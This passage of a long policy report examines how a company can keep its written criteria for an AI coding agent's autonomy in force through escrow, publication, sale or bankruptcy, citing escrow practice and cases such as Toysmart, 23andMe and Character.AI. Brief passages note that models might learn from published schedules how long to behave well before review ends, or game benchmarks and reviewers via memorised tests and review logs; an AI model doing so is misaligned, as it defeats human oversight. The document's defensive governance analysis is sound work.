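| Look for missing parts | Confirm that each entry has all its fields, and that each permission has an entry |
| Rebuild the software | Recalculate a past promotion from the log and see whether the result is the same |
| Have the customer's own staff rebuild it | Have people who never met the authors apply the criteria |
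| Recreate the whole live system | Repeat a trial with the same model version and review tool |

In Escode's usual process, the vendor takes part in the rebuild while a consultant watches and writes a step-by-step guide. This produces a better deposit, but it doesn't show that anyone could do the rebuild without the vendor. The most important test for a schedule is therefore the one done by people who never met its authors.

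The available figures on failed deposits come from companies that sell verification. Iron Mountain's *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009) reports, from the escrow agent's own statistics, that 66 percent of deposits were incomplete and 92 percent needed further input from programmers. In an undated FAQ, Iron Mountain put the incomplete share at over 76 percent and added that 38 percent of verified deposits had no configuration or build instructions. Those figures cover deposits that customers sent in for analysis, which may be worse than average, and the company had an interest in making the problem look serious.

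I found no independent figure for escrow deposits. The nearest comparison is with academic software. In *Measuring Reproducibility in Computer Systems Research*, Collberg, Proebsting and colleagues (2013) obtained the code behind 231 computer science papers and gave student assistants 30 minutes of working time to build each program. The students built 123, of which 102 ran without errors. With more time, they would presumably have built some of the others. Academics also aren't contractually required to prepare code for strangers, so the result can't confirm Iron Mountain's percentages, but it makes it believable that many deposits fail when nobody checks them.

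An autonomy schedule can be incomplete in the same way as software without build instructions. A deposit could contain the limit of no harmful merges in 2,995 and the full log but omit the definition of a harmful merge, and the file listing would still look complete.

### What happens if the depositor goes bankrupt

In a US bankruptcy, a trustee (or the bankrupt company acting as one) may reject contracts under which both sides still have duties. Software licences often fall into this group, because the vendor owes maintenance and the customer owes confidentiality.

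In 1985 a federal appeals court allowed Richmond Metal Finishers, which was bankrupt, to reject a technology licence it had granted to Lubrizol. The court asked whether both sides still had duties and whether rejection would benefit Richmond. It didn't weigh the harm to Lubrizol, which lost the technology and could only claim money from a bankrupt firm. Raymond writes that the judges acknowledged their decision might discourage people from dealing with companies in financial difficulty, but thought only Congress could change the rule.

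Congress protected licensees in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code. If a trustee rejects a licence of intellectual property, the licensee can choose to keep its existing rights for the rest of the term, as long as it continues to pay royalties. The licensee can't make the vendor keep providing maintenance, but the trustee must not interfere with any right the licensee has, under the licence or a supplementary agreement, to obtain the material from someone else, such as an escrow agent. The Supreme Court weakened the Lubrizol decision further in 2019, when it held in a trademark case, *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology*, that rejection doesn't cancel rights a licence has already granted.

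Bankruptcy can still interfere with the release. Section 365(e) of the US Bankruptcy Code generally invalidates clauses that change a contract because one side has gone bankrupt, so a clause that releases the deposit if the vendor files for bankruptcy may be unenforceable. Filing also triggers an automatic stay, which stops people from taking the bankrupt company's property. If that property includes the deposit, the beneficiary can't collect it without the court's permission, and the agent may have to give it to the trustee.

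Lawyers have several responses. Raymond quotes practitioners who advised replacing bankruptcy as a release condition with an objective event, such as the vendor's failure to maintain the software. Drafters also state that the escrow agreement is supplementary to the licence, grant the licence at signing rather than at release, and transfer ownership of the deposited copy to the agent or beneficiary. Baldia still lists bankruptcy among the common release conditions, which does little harm if the other conditions are sufficient on their own.

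These protections were designed for licensees, and an autonomy schedule has no licensees. An evaluator named only as the recipient of the documents might get no help from section 365(n). The coding company should therefore grant its beneficiary a licence to copy and use the schedule from the start. Courts don't appear to have considered such a licence, and other countries have different rules, so the company would need advice from a bankruptcy lawyer.

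### Escrow in the domain-name system

Domain names are a working example of escrow for people who never signed the contract. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system, appoints a registry operator for each generic top-level domain, such as .wed. The operator's database records who has registered each name. If the database disappeared, registrants could lose their websites and email addresses.

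ICANN (2026) sets out the escrow rules in the standard registry agreement that its board approved on 12 March. Every Sunday the operator sends a full copy of its data to an independent agent, and on the other six days it sends either a full copy or the changes. The operator encrypts each deposit so that the agent can open it even if the operator no longer exists. The operator must also state that it has inspected the deposit and found it complete and accurate. Within 24 hours the agent checks the deposit's format and completeness and reports the result to ICANN. The agent also reports any missing deposit.

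ICANN must approve the agent and the contract, which has to name ICANN as a beneficiary. If the operator stops paying, the agent tells ICANN, which has 15 days to pay the bill and can reclaim the money later.

ICANN can demand everything the agent holds if the operator fails to send a valid full copy in any eight-day period starting on a Sunday. The previous agreement required ICANN to give notice and wait another seven days. Other grounds for release include bankruptcy, the end of the registry agreement and the failure of a critical service. The agent must hand over the data within 24 hours of ICANN's written notice, and the operator does not get a 30-day period to object. ICANN, or a company it chooses, automatically receives a permanent free licence to use the data to run or transfer the domain.

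Data alone wouldn't keep websites reachable, so ICANN also has contracts with three standby operators. ICANN's *Emergency Back-end Registry Operator* names them as Nominet and the Canadian and Chinese national registries. When ICANN declares an emergency, one of them takes over five critical functions, including directing traffic to registered names and making the escrow deposits, but not extras such as web hosting. The standby contracts provide for tests at least once a year, according to an ICANN document on their implementation.

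The trade news site Domain Incite has covered the system's use in practice. The .wed registry, Atgron, sold names to engaged couples for about $50 a year but charged $30,000 for renewal after two years. When Nominet took over .wed in December 2017, 39 names were left. Nominet later took over .desi, which had 1,743 names, .nowruz, which had about a dozen, and four domains that had never opened to customers. The system has therefore worked for small failures, but these cases provide little evidence of how it would handle a large one.

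ICANN's *FAQ About Emergency Back-end Registry Operators (EBERO)* states a preference for resolving an emergency within 12 months. Nominet had been looking after .wed for about seven years when .nowruz failed, and ICANN's plan to auction .wed had been unsuccessful. A caretaker can keep a service running unchanged for a long time, but someone still has to be willing to take it over.

The escrow agent may also stop providing the service. NCC Group stopped providing escrow for registrars, the companies that sell domain names, on 1 November 2024, and ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Program* directed NCC Group's remaining clients to instructions for moving to another agent. Agents in ordinary software escrow can often resign with 60 days' notice. The contract for an autonomy schedule should require a departing agent to transfer the deposit to a new agent rather than return it to the company.

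Adapted for an autonomy schedule, the arrangement might look like this:

| Part | Domain registry | Autonomy schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | The database of registered names | The criteria, the reasons for them, past decisions and tests |
| Frequency | Daily | Monthly, and after every promotion, demotion or amendment |
| Check | Format and completeness, within 24 hours | The same within a week, and a recalculated promotion once a year |
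| Beneficiary | ICANN | An outside evaluator or a trust |
| Missed deposit | Grounds for release after eight days | Grounds for release after 45 days |
| Standby | Another operator runs the critical functions | A contractor reviews the agent's work, or the agent loses its extra permissions |
| Money | A bond from the operator pays for the standby | The company pays several years' fees in advance |

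The deadline for missed deposits is the most useful part to copy. If management dissolves the team that owns the schedule, nobody sends the next deposit, and the agent notices without needing any information from inside the company. With monthly deposits, the agent would notice within about six weeks. With quarterly deposits and 30 days' grace, it could take four months, and by then the former authors might remember too little to help.

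A script could make this signal unreliable by sending the same files every month long after the team has gone. Each deposit should therefore include a short signed statement in which the schedule owner gives their name and confirms that they have read the deposited schedule.

### What AI escrow covers now

Some companies already sell what they call AI escrow, which is meant to keep a customer's AI running if its provider fails. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* lists model weights, prompts, training data, agent logic and deployment settings among the materials a vendor or user can deposit. Codekeeper copies materials daily, checks them monthly and offers to rebuild the system.

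The list doesn't include safety criteria or the reasons for an agent's limits. A customer who recovered an agent this way might get its permissions but not the evidence that justified them. The agent could then continue merging changes without review, and nobody would know under what conditions review was supposed to resume.

No AI developer is publicly known to have placed its safety criteria in escrow. Escrow contracts are usually private, so one could exist, but a company that wants one will probably have to write its own. It could reuse some of the technical work done for domain names, because *Registry Data Escrow Specification* (Lozano, 2020) defines a deposit format designed to hold other kinds of records as well.

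### What to put in the deposit

The deposit should begin with a one-page guide that lists the contents, explains which version of the schedule applied on which dates, and names people who can answer questions. The rest of the deposit has five parts:

- **Criteria.** Every version of every entry, with all eleven fields, and the rules for amending them.
- **Rationale records.** The assumptions, rejected alternatives and doubts behind each criterion, with the recordings of interviews with departing authors.
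- **Decision history.** Every promotion, refusal, demotion and amendment, with the name of the person who decided and the evidence they used. Borderline cases belong here too, such as the page with the right price and the old refund rule.
- **Test materials.** The trial logs, the faults that the company planted to test its reviewers, any benchmark questions, and a description of the review tool.
- **Identifiers.** A record of exactly which system each piece of evidence describes.

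The identifiers need care because "release 3.2" means nothing once the company's records are gone. A developer that has the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can record a hash of the weights file, so that anyone who later receives a model can check whether it is the one that passed the trial. The coding company rents its model and can't do this, but it can record the vendor's full version name, the dates of use, and hashes of its own instructions and tools. If the vendor withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the trial, but a successor can at least see that the evidence doesn't apply to the replacement.

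Before each deposit, staff should remove customers' personal data and any passwords. If the deposit is encrypted, someone outside the company should also have the key, since otherwise the deposit would be unreadable in the situation it was meant for.

### Who should receive it

In software escrow, the beneficiary is easy to identify because one customer has paid for a licence and would suffer if the software stopped working. An autonomy schedule has no licensee by default. The people it protects include the company's customers and sometimes the public, most of whom don't know it exists.

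The AI system might also have an interest in the schedule. Anthropic, for example, presents greater autonomy as something it owes Claude as trust increases. But an AI system has no legal standing, so it can't sign an escrow contract, receive the deposit or sue for its release. A person or organization would have to hold those rights for it. Some US states allow trusts that serve a purpose instead of a person, with an appointed enforcer, and a developer could try to create one to uphold such a promise, though this would be legally untested.

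| Beneficiary | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can sometimes demand answers and impose penalties | May have no authority over ordinary autonomy decisions, and its priorities change with the government |
| Trust | Can exist solely to protect the schedule | Needs money, technical advice and replacements for its own trustees |
| Evaluator | Can understand the criteria and run the tests | Has no power over the company, may depend on it for access, and could itself close |
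| Successor | Is the one who has to apply the schedule | Nobody knows in advance who it will be, and it may prefer not to receive the schedule |
| Customers | Have contracts and a reason to enforce them | Care mainly about their own service, and some may be competitors |

An evaluator seems the best main beneficiary for most companies, because a deposit is of little use to someone who can't interpret it. Developers will sometimes trust an evaluator with confidential material, as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report showed. The contract could require the evaluator to give a copy to whoever takes over the AI system and to tell the largest customers about the release. A second beneficiary should receive the same rights if the evaluator closes. For the most capable models, a regulator would be a sensible second beneficiary.

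The licence should cover what a beneficiary would need to do. ICANN's wording, which covers any use related to operating or transferring the domain, is a good starting point. For the coding company, the licence might cover any use related to supervising the agent, including giving the criteria to a successor and quoting them in public. It should forbid training a model on the test materials.

### Draft release conditions

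A good release condition describes an event that an outsider can confirm. "The company stops taking the schedule seriously" covers the real worry, but the agent couldn't act on it. The following conditions are more practical:

| Draft condition | Who could verify it |
|---|---|
| Forty-five days have passed since the last valid deposit. | The escrow agent, from its own records |
| The company abolishes the office of schedule owner, or leaves it vacant for 30 days. | The escrow agent, from the missing signature; the last owner can also report it |
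| Within 90 days, more than half of the people listed as able to interpret the schedule stop working on it. | The escrow agent, by writing to each of them at a private address they have supplied |
| Another organization gains control of the AI system. | The buyer or seller, who must notify the agent; public filings, if there are any |
| The company stops supervising the AI system while somebody continues to run it. | Customers or the hosting provider, with confirmation from an auditor |
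| The company loosens a criterion without a recorded amendment. | An auditor who can see the live permission settings |
| The company requests release, or a court or regulator orders it. | The escrow agent, from the written request or order |

The condition about an unrecorded change is the hardest to enforce. A manager who deliberately ignores the schedule can keep the office filled and send perfect deposits every month. Only someone with access to the live settings would notice, so the company would have to let an auditor compare them with the deposit, perhaps twice a year. Many companies will refuse, and then it is better to leave the condition out, because nobody could check it.

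The company shouldn't be able to block every release just by objecting. Where the escrow agent can confirm the event from its own records, it could hand over the documents after five days' notice. For the other conditions, the company might have 14 days to object, and an arbitrator another 30 to decide. During that time, the company may not promote any AI agent.

A quick procedure will cause some false alarms, for example when the schedule owner is in hospital and nobody else sends the deposit. Releasing a schedule by mistake matters less than releasing source code by mistake, which could give away a vendor's whole business. The coding company would be embarrassed if a competitor learned why its limit is 1 in 1,000, but it probably wouldn't lose many sales.

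None of the draft conditions mentions bankruptcy, but a bankrupt company would probably trigger one of them anyway by missing a deposit or losing the schedule owner. The automatic stay could still delay the release, which is a good reason to keep at least part of the schedule somewhere that doesn't depend on a release.

### Publishing the schedule instead

A company can publish its criteria on a public website at almost no cost. Publishing requires no agent, beneficiary or release condition, and a bankruptcy trustee can't take back copies that other people have already made. Outsiders can also comment while the authors are still there to answer. If Anthropic had put the old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in escrow instead of online, the text would have survived, but outsiders couldn't have compared the versions.

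Open-source software, whose code anyone can read, is a similar alternative to software escrow. Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, cited the move to open source, the short life of software and the rarity of releases from escrow as reasons to doubt that escrow was necessary. Rarity is a weak objection, since people buy insurance against rare events. The short life of software is a stronger one, because an old autonomy schedule may describe a model that nobody uses. But unlike outdated code, which may not run, an outdated schedule can still show a successor how its authors thought.

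Developers already publish some of their criteria. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies that set out when developers will evaluate their models and what would make them halt development. Publishing a complete autonomy schedule would go further and carry more risk. An attacker who knows that engineers read only one in five changes can roughly estimate the chance of slipping something past them. Employees may be less frank about their doubts if customers will read what they write. Future models may learn from the published schedule how long they have to behave well before review ends.

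Test materials are the hardest part to publish safely, because a model trained on them could pass without being any better at the job. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and a pass mark of 70 percent. A model that can solve 40 percent of such questions unaided has memorized the answers to 120 of the 200. It gets those 120 right and solves 32 of the other 80, for a score of 76 percent. The company promotes it, though it would have scored about 40 percent without the memorized answers.

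Keeping the questions in a vault only partly prevents this. Each time the coding company runs the test on a rented model, it sends the questions to the vendor, which may keep them. The company needs a contract that forbids the vendor from training on them, and it should regularly replace some of the questions. A deposit that explains how the authors wrote the questions stays useful longer than one that contains only the questions, because a successor can use the explanation to write new ones.

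A successor is also a poor choice to hold the tests, because it controls the model, could train it on the questions, and would save money if the model passed. The evaluator could keep the tests instead, run them when the successor asks to promote the model, and report only the result. The count of harmful merges is less vulnerable because real work has no set answers to learn in advance, but a model trained on the review log could learn which faults reviewers tend to miss.

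The company could therefore divide the schedule by how much harm disclosure would do:

| Material | Where to keep it |
|---|---|
| Criteria, amendments and most of the reasons | Public website |
| Decision history, recorded interviews and details of security checks | Escrow, for release to the evaluator and the successor |
| Test questions, planted faults and review logs | Escrow, for release to the evaluator only |

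The company can also publish a hash of each confidential deposit on the day it sends it. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but after a release anyone with the files can use it to confirm that nobody has altered them. A company that can take only one measure should generally publish the criteria and reasons, unless the criteria would help attackers, because people are more likely to read a public page than to open an escrow deposit.

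### What escrow cannot do

Escrow solves the problem of a lost record by protecting the text and giving somebody access to it. It also helps with lost meaning if the authors included their reasons and borderline cases. It can't pass on a reviewer's ability to spot a bad change that looks fine, and it doesn't give anyone the authority to promote or demote an agent once the responsible office no longer exists.

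Escrow also doesn't oblige a successor to follow the schedule. In source-code escrow, the customer wants to use what it receives, but whoever takes over the coding company's agent may find the schedule expensive to follow and have good reason to ignore it. The contract of sale would need separate terms to bind a buyer. Without them, the evaluator with the released deposit could only point out, in public if the licence allows it, that the buyer has dropped a rule without answering the reasons for it.

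ICANN can do more because it controls who runs each domain and has a standby operator ready. An equivalent for AI agents would be a contractor that keeps reviewing their work while the successor decides what to do. The coding company could arrange this with a firm that already knows its website. The expiry date in the permission system is a cheaper substitute. It works even if nobody opens the deposit, provided the successor leaves the permission check in place.

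## Keeping the schedule in force through a sale or bankruptcy

A buyer's obligation to keep the permission check depends mostly on how it acquires the AI system. Deals that look alike in the news can leave the schedule's authors, its records and the system with different parties.

### Four ways for an AI system to change hands

In a **merger**, or a purchase of all the shares, the buyer gets the whole coding company, including its staff, files, agent and customer contracts. A promise in a customer contract binds whichever company survives. Of the four events, this one disrupts a schedule the least, at least initially. But an internal policy isn't a contract, so the new owners can change it as freely as the old ones could. If they combine two engineering departments, the head of quality who owns the schedule may lose their post.

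In an **asset sale**, the buyer takes only the assets the contract lists and generally takes on only the obligations it agrees to. If the contract lists the agent, its instructions and its tools but not the autonomy schedule, the schedule stays with the seller, which no longer needs it. In the US, the buyer offers jobs only to the employees it wants, while in the EU and the UK, employees usually move with the business they work in.

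A **bankruptcy sale** is usually an asset sale completed in less time, and many of the staff may already have left. The court can let the buyer take the property free of most earlier claims. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that Character.AI, a chatbot service, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and scheduled its auction for 1 December, 50 days later. Under the draft escrow conditions, an evaluator would receive the schedule 45 days after the last deposit, plus five days' notice. If Character.AI had made its last deposit on the day it filed, the documents would have arrived on the day of the auction, too late to influence the bids. The start of a sale process should therefore also be a release condition.

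The fourth event is a **licence-and-hire deal**, in which a large company licenses a smaller one's technology and hires its leading staff without buying the company. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool. It also hired Windsurf's chief executive, a co-founder and some of the researchers. Within days, Cognition agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf, including the product, the brand and most of the staff. If Windsurf had had an autonomy schedule, the people most likely to have written it would have gone to Google while the agent and the documents went to Cognition, without anyone breaking a promise.

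| Event | People | Documents | Model | Promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger or share purchase | Stay at first | Come with the company | Comes with the company | Contracts still bind; new owners can change internal policies |
| Asset sale | Move if the buyer hires them | Move if the contract lists them | Moves if the contract lists it; a rented model also needs the vendor's consent | The buyer takes on what it accepts or the law imposes |
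| Bankruptcy sale | Many have already left | Move if listed; nobody may look after the rest | Goes to the winning bidder | The court can cut off many claims, but general laws still apply |
| Licence-and-hire deal | Leading staff go to the licensee | Mostly stay | Both companies can use it | Stay with the company that lost its leading staff |

### Promises about customers' data

No court appears to have decided whether a buyer must follow a seller's criteria for AI autonomy. Privacy promises are the closest precedent. Like the criteria, they are written limits that a company places on its own conduct, and a buyer could make or save money by ignoring them.

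From September 1999, Toysmart, an online toy shop, promised never to share customers' information with a third party. In May 2000 it closed and put its customer list up for sale. TRUSTe, a non-profit that had licensed Toysmart to display a privacy seal, alerted the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC, which enforces US law against deceptive business practices, sued in July.

The settlement allowed Toysmart to sell the list only with the whole website, and only to a buyer in a related market that took over the privacy promise. The buyer would have needed customers' active consent to use their old data in new ways. The FTC approved these terms three to two. One of the dissenters, Orson Swindle, objected that "'never' really means never".

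The list was never sold. InternetNews' *Settlement Reached in Toysmart List Case* reported that 44 state attorneys general had intervened over the data of 250,000 customers. *FTC vs. Toysmart* (Bronski, Chen and colleagues, 2001) recounts that in January 2001 a Disney subsidiary that owned 60 percent of Toysmart agreed to pay the creditors $50,000 to have the list destroyed. In InternetNews' view, Disney's real aim was to end the bad publicity.

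Congress responded in 2005. If a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids it to pass on personal information, it can now sell that information only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if a court approves the sale after the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman and nobody has shown that it would break another law. The ombudsman can advise the court on how the sale would affect customers' privacy and on less harmful alternatives, according to FindLaw's *11 U.S.C. § 332*.

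*Data Privacy in Bankruptcy*, a note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that this hasn't worked well. Ombudsmen can't appoint themselves, companies word their sales to avoid having one, and many ombudsman reports reuse text from earlier cases. In cases up to mid-2020, the median ombudsman worked about 30 hours. An outsider defending an autonomy schedule might get no more time, which is another reason to keep each entry short and include the rationale for it.

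### What the 23andMe judge decided

In 2025 the genetic-testing company 23andMe sold its business in bankruptcy for $305 million to a non-profit headed by Anne Wojcicki, a co-founder and former chief executive of the company. More than 30 states and the District of Columbia initially objected, mostly over the genetic data of about 13 million customers. The opinion approving the sale, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, shows how much the wording of a promise matters.

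The ombudsman wanted to count everything 23andMe had told customers about privacy, including statements elsewhere on its website and the terms in force when each person signed up. The judge ruled that under the 2005 law only the formal privacy policy counted, in the version in force on the day of the filing. Since 2007, that policy had included a warning that a sale of the company's assets might include customers' information.

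A court that took the same approach to AI autonomy might ignore a promise in a chief executive's essay, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research. A company could also loosen its schedule the week before it files for bankruptcy. The judge acknowledged the same danger with privacy policies, citing a legal scholar who called the rule "an invitation for mischief". A notice period in customer contracts would make a last-minute change harder.

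The opinion also distinguishes a transfer of data from a change of owner. Some states require a customer's consent before a testing company discloses or transfers genetic data to certain recipients. 23andMe planned to move its data into a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary. The judge held that neither step broke the states' laws, which did not regulate who owned the subsidiary. A clause that binds "any company to which we transfer the agent" could fail in the same way, because in a share sale the agent stays with the same company, so the clause needs to cover a change of owner as well.

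The judge did agree with the states on one point, rejecting 23andMe's claim that state laws restricting the transfer of data didn't apply to a sale consistent with its privacy policy. So a legal duty can survive a bankruptcy that would end a voluntary commitment.

The buyer agreed to keep 23andMe's privacy policy, preserve customers' right to delete their data, restrict later sales and set up a privacy advisory board. Meanwhile, about 1.9 million customers had deleted their accounts. An appeals court later let the sale go ahead, according to *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward*, an account by 23andMe's lawyers at Paul, Weiss.

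### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI put up for sale an AI service whose safety limits were in dispute. Its first proposed contract covered more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the contract didn't require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections or limit its use of the chats. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential.

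The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. They wanted the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from the sale. They also wanted to exclude models trained on such data, and they cited cases in which the FTC had ordered companies to destroy models (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The US Trustee, a Justice Department official, appointed an ombudsman on 18 November, only 13 days before the auction.

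The states also argued that the platform couldn't be sold without the safeguards that their consumer-protection and companion-chatbot laws require. This is their closest argument to a defense of an autonomy schedule, because it concerns what the AI may do after the sale. But it relies on laws about chatbots, and few laws cover how much review a coding agent needs.

On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), user data will move with the platform, but minors' accounts and data won't. The AI models will move too, and the announcement includes no exception for any trained on minors' chats. The sale still needed the court's approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

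The exclusion of minors' data looks like a response to the objections, though the company may have had other reasons. It is also specific enough for a court to enforce. The announcement adds that the buyer is committed to "maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of Character.AI. Without written criteria, nobody could show that the buyer had broken that commitment.

### Who would defend an autonomy criterion

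The privacy promises had defenders because the companies had made them to particular people, who gave their data in return. Breaking such a promise can be a deceptive practice, so the FTC could sue, and state attorneys general could enforce their own states' laws. Voters also care about privacy, especially where children are involved.

The limit of no harmful merges in 2,995 has almost none of these advantages. The coding company made it for its own use, most customers have never heard of it, and nobody is obviously harmed on the day a buyer stops reviewing changes. The ombudsman's role covers only personal information. Creditors would probably be better off without the limit, because a buyer who had to keep full review for a year might bid roughly $70,000 less. That estimate assumes 100 changes a week at ten minutes each, or about 870 hours a year, at $80 an hour.

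While it is still in business, the company can make commitments that others could enforce later. If it promises human review in a customer's contract, the customer can claim for a breach and appear in bankruptcy court as a creditor. If it advertises that engineers review every change to the payment code, a successor that keeps the advertisement but drops the review may be deceiving customers, and the FTC could investigate. California's attorney general can enforce SB 53 against the largest developers, but that law covers catastrophic risks, not ordinary promotions to greater autonomy. An evaluator with a copy of the schedule could explain it to any of these parties but wouldn't necessarily have a right to sue.

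### How DeepMind Health lost its review panel

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, gave outsiders this kind of role in 2016, when it invited a panel of unpaid independent reviewers to examine its health work. That work centred on Streams, an app that warned hospital staff about patients with kidney injuries. The reviewers could question staff, commission audits and publish their findings. DeepMind had also promised not to link patients' data to Google accounts or products.

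In June 2018 the panel advised DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from its parent company, so that its commitments would last. That November, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move into Google. The panel came to an end, and DeepMind explained that it had designed the panel for a British unit and that the panel was unlikely to suit a global one.

No evidence has emerged that Google then linked the patients' data to its accounts. But the people whose job was to check had gone, so outsiders were less likely to find out if it had.

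The hospitals were in a stronger position than the panel because they had contracts and controlled the patient data. DeepMind needed their agreement before Google could take over the contracts. The process lasted until September 2019, and one hospital trust, Yeovil, chose not to continue. The panel probably understood DeepMind's commitments better than most of the hospitals did, but it had no contractual right to stop the move. An evaluator who agrees to oversee an autonomy schedule should ask for such a right at the start.

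### Tools for binding a successor

A company can try to bind its successor through the sale contract, a licence, its own charter or an outsider's veto. For each of these, it matters who can enforce the rule and who can give it up:

| Tool | Who can enforce it | Who can waive it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant (a promise in the sale contract) | The seller, and any outsider the contract gives that right | The buyer and seller together, unless the contract requires an outsider's consent | The seller may soon cease to exist |
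| Licence condition on the model | The model's owner | The model's owner | A buyer of the model itself becomes the owner |
| Charter provision | Directors and some shareholders, through the courts | Usually the board and a shareholder vote | Doesn't bind a buyer of the assets |
| Veto held by a trust or shareholder | The holder | The holder, or anyone able to overrule it | Carries much less weight in bankruptcy |

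A covenant seems the best choice for most sales, because it can cover the agent directly and works whether or not the staff move. The company's lawyers could attach a draft to the schedule well before anyone plans a sale. It might read:

> For 24 months after closing, the buyer will apply the attached autonomy schedule to the agent and to any system that replaces it. The buyer may change the schedule only under its amendment rules, and will send the evaluator each change and the reasons for it 30 days in advance. These duties continue if the buyer's owners change, and any later buyer of the agent must accept them in writing. The evaluator may enforce this clause and ask a court to order the buyer to restore human review. The buyer and seller may not waive or amend this clause without the evaluator's written consent.

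Without the clause's last two sentences, a buyer could persuade the seller to drop the clause, or wait until the seller had shut down and could no longer enforce it. The evaluator needs the right to ask for a court order because it loses no money when a buyer stops reading changes, so damages would be hard to prove.

The time limit makes the clause easier to accept because two years is enough for the buyer to run its own 30-week trial and write its own criteria.

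In a bankruptcy, the sale contract will include the covenant only if the buyer agrees to it or the court makes it a condition, so somebody has to ask for it early, preferably before the company chooses an opening bidder. A judge is more likely to listen to a large customer with a claim against the company than to an aggrieved former employee.

A **licence condition** suits deals in which the original owner keeps the model. In a licence-and-hire deal, for example, the smaller company could let the larger one use its agent only under the schedule, and end the licence if the larger company removes a constraint too early. The owner would need some way to see the live permission settings. A weakness is that the owner can waive the condition, and might do so to keep the licence fees and avoid a dispute.

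A **charter provision** could require a board vote before the company loosens any criterion. It would last through changes of management, but new owners could amend it after a takeover. Customers usually can't enforce it. Even in a Delaware public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over that balance.

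A **veto** is most useful before a deal, because its holder can refuse consent until the buyer accepts the covenant. The covenant remains after the holder sells its shares or loses its role. A company that can arrange both a veto and a covenant should, though few small companies will find an investor willing to hold a veto for this purpose.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic has given an outside body power over its board. This matters here because the company promises Claude more autonomy "as trust increases", and whoever controls the board can influence whether that promise lasts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public, describes five classes of stock:

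| Holder | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | Otherwise has no vote on general shareholder matters |
| A company owned by the seven co-founders (Class F) | Has 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote | Can't elect the trust's directors |
| Other employees (Class E) | Vote on certain limited matters | Have no general vote |
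| Ordinary shareholders (Class A) | Share the other 49.9 percent of the general vote | The founders can outvote all of them together |
| Mainly strategic business partners (Class N) | Have the same economic rights as Class A | Have no vote, except where the law requires one |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that after the November offering, the general vote elected three of the seven directors and the trust elected four. Filling one of the trust's four board seats requires additional approval. The trust has places for five trustees, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit.

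The trust therefore can't directly veto a decision to give Claude more or less autonomy, and the board only has to consult it on changes to the safety policy. The trust can still replace the directors responsible. The threat of this is powerful, but replacing directors is a slow way to correct a decision.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that founders and employees can overrule the trust if they vote together. Mowshowitz also expects control to pass to the trust once enough founders have left, but thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If so, the trustees may protect the company's stated purpose without having strong views on a particular criterion.

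The original trust also had an override. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise over time, as the technology became more powerful. Founders have some reason to include an override, since trustees can make mistakes or stop doing their job, but it also gives a determined group of insiders a way to remove the check.

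Outsiders can now at least read the terms of the trust agreement. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out on 7 October 2026 that the agreement wasn't public, and Anthropic filed it with the registration statement less than three weeks later.

Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the trustees, the company and the founders' company all have the right to enforce the agreement. Other shareholders have that right only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant voting power for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. Amazon and Google each own more than 13 percent of Anthropic's stock, but their Class N shares have no general vote, so those shares probably wouldn't help them qualify. Customers and Claude have no right to enforce the agreement.

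If a larger company offered to buy Anthropic through a merger, Delaware law would normally require approval from both the board and the shareholders. The trust's directors could refuse to recommend the deal, and the founders could vote it down, so the buyer would usually have to persuade both groups. If Anthropic had written criteria for Claude's autonomy, either group could insist that the buyer accept them.

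An asset sale would also need both approvals if it covered substantially all of the business. After the sale, the trust would still elect most of Anthropic's directors, but Anthropic would no longer control the models. The trust's power comes from a share in Anthropic, so it wouldn't extend to Claude's new owner.

### The OpenAI Foundation and the attorneys general

Public officials outside the company can enforce OpenAI's equivalent. A non-profit controls OpenAI's business, and state attorneys general supervise how charities use their assets. Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?* reports that in September 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California told OpenAI's board that its planned restructuring was subject to their review.

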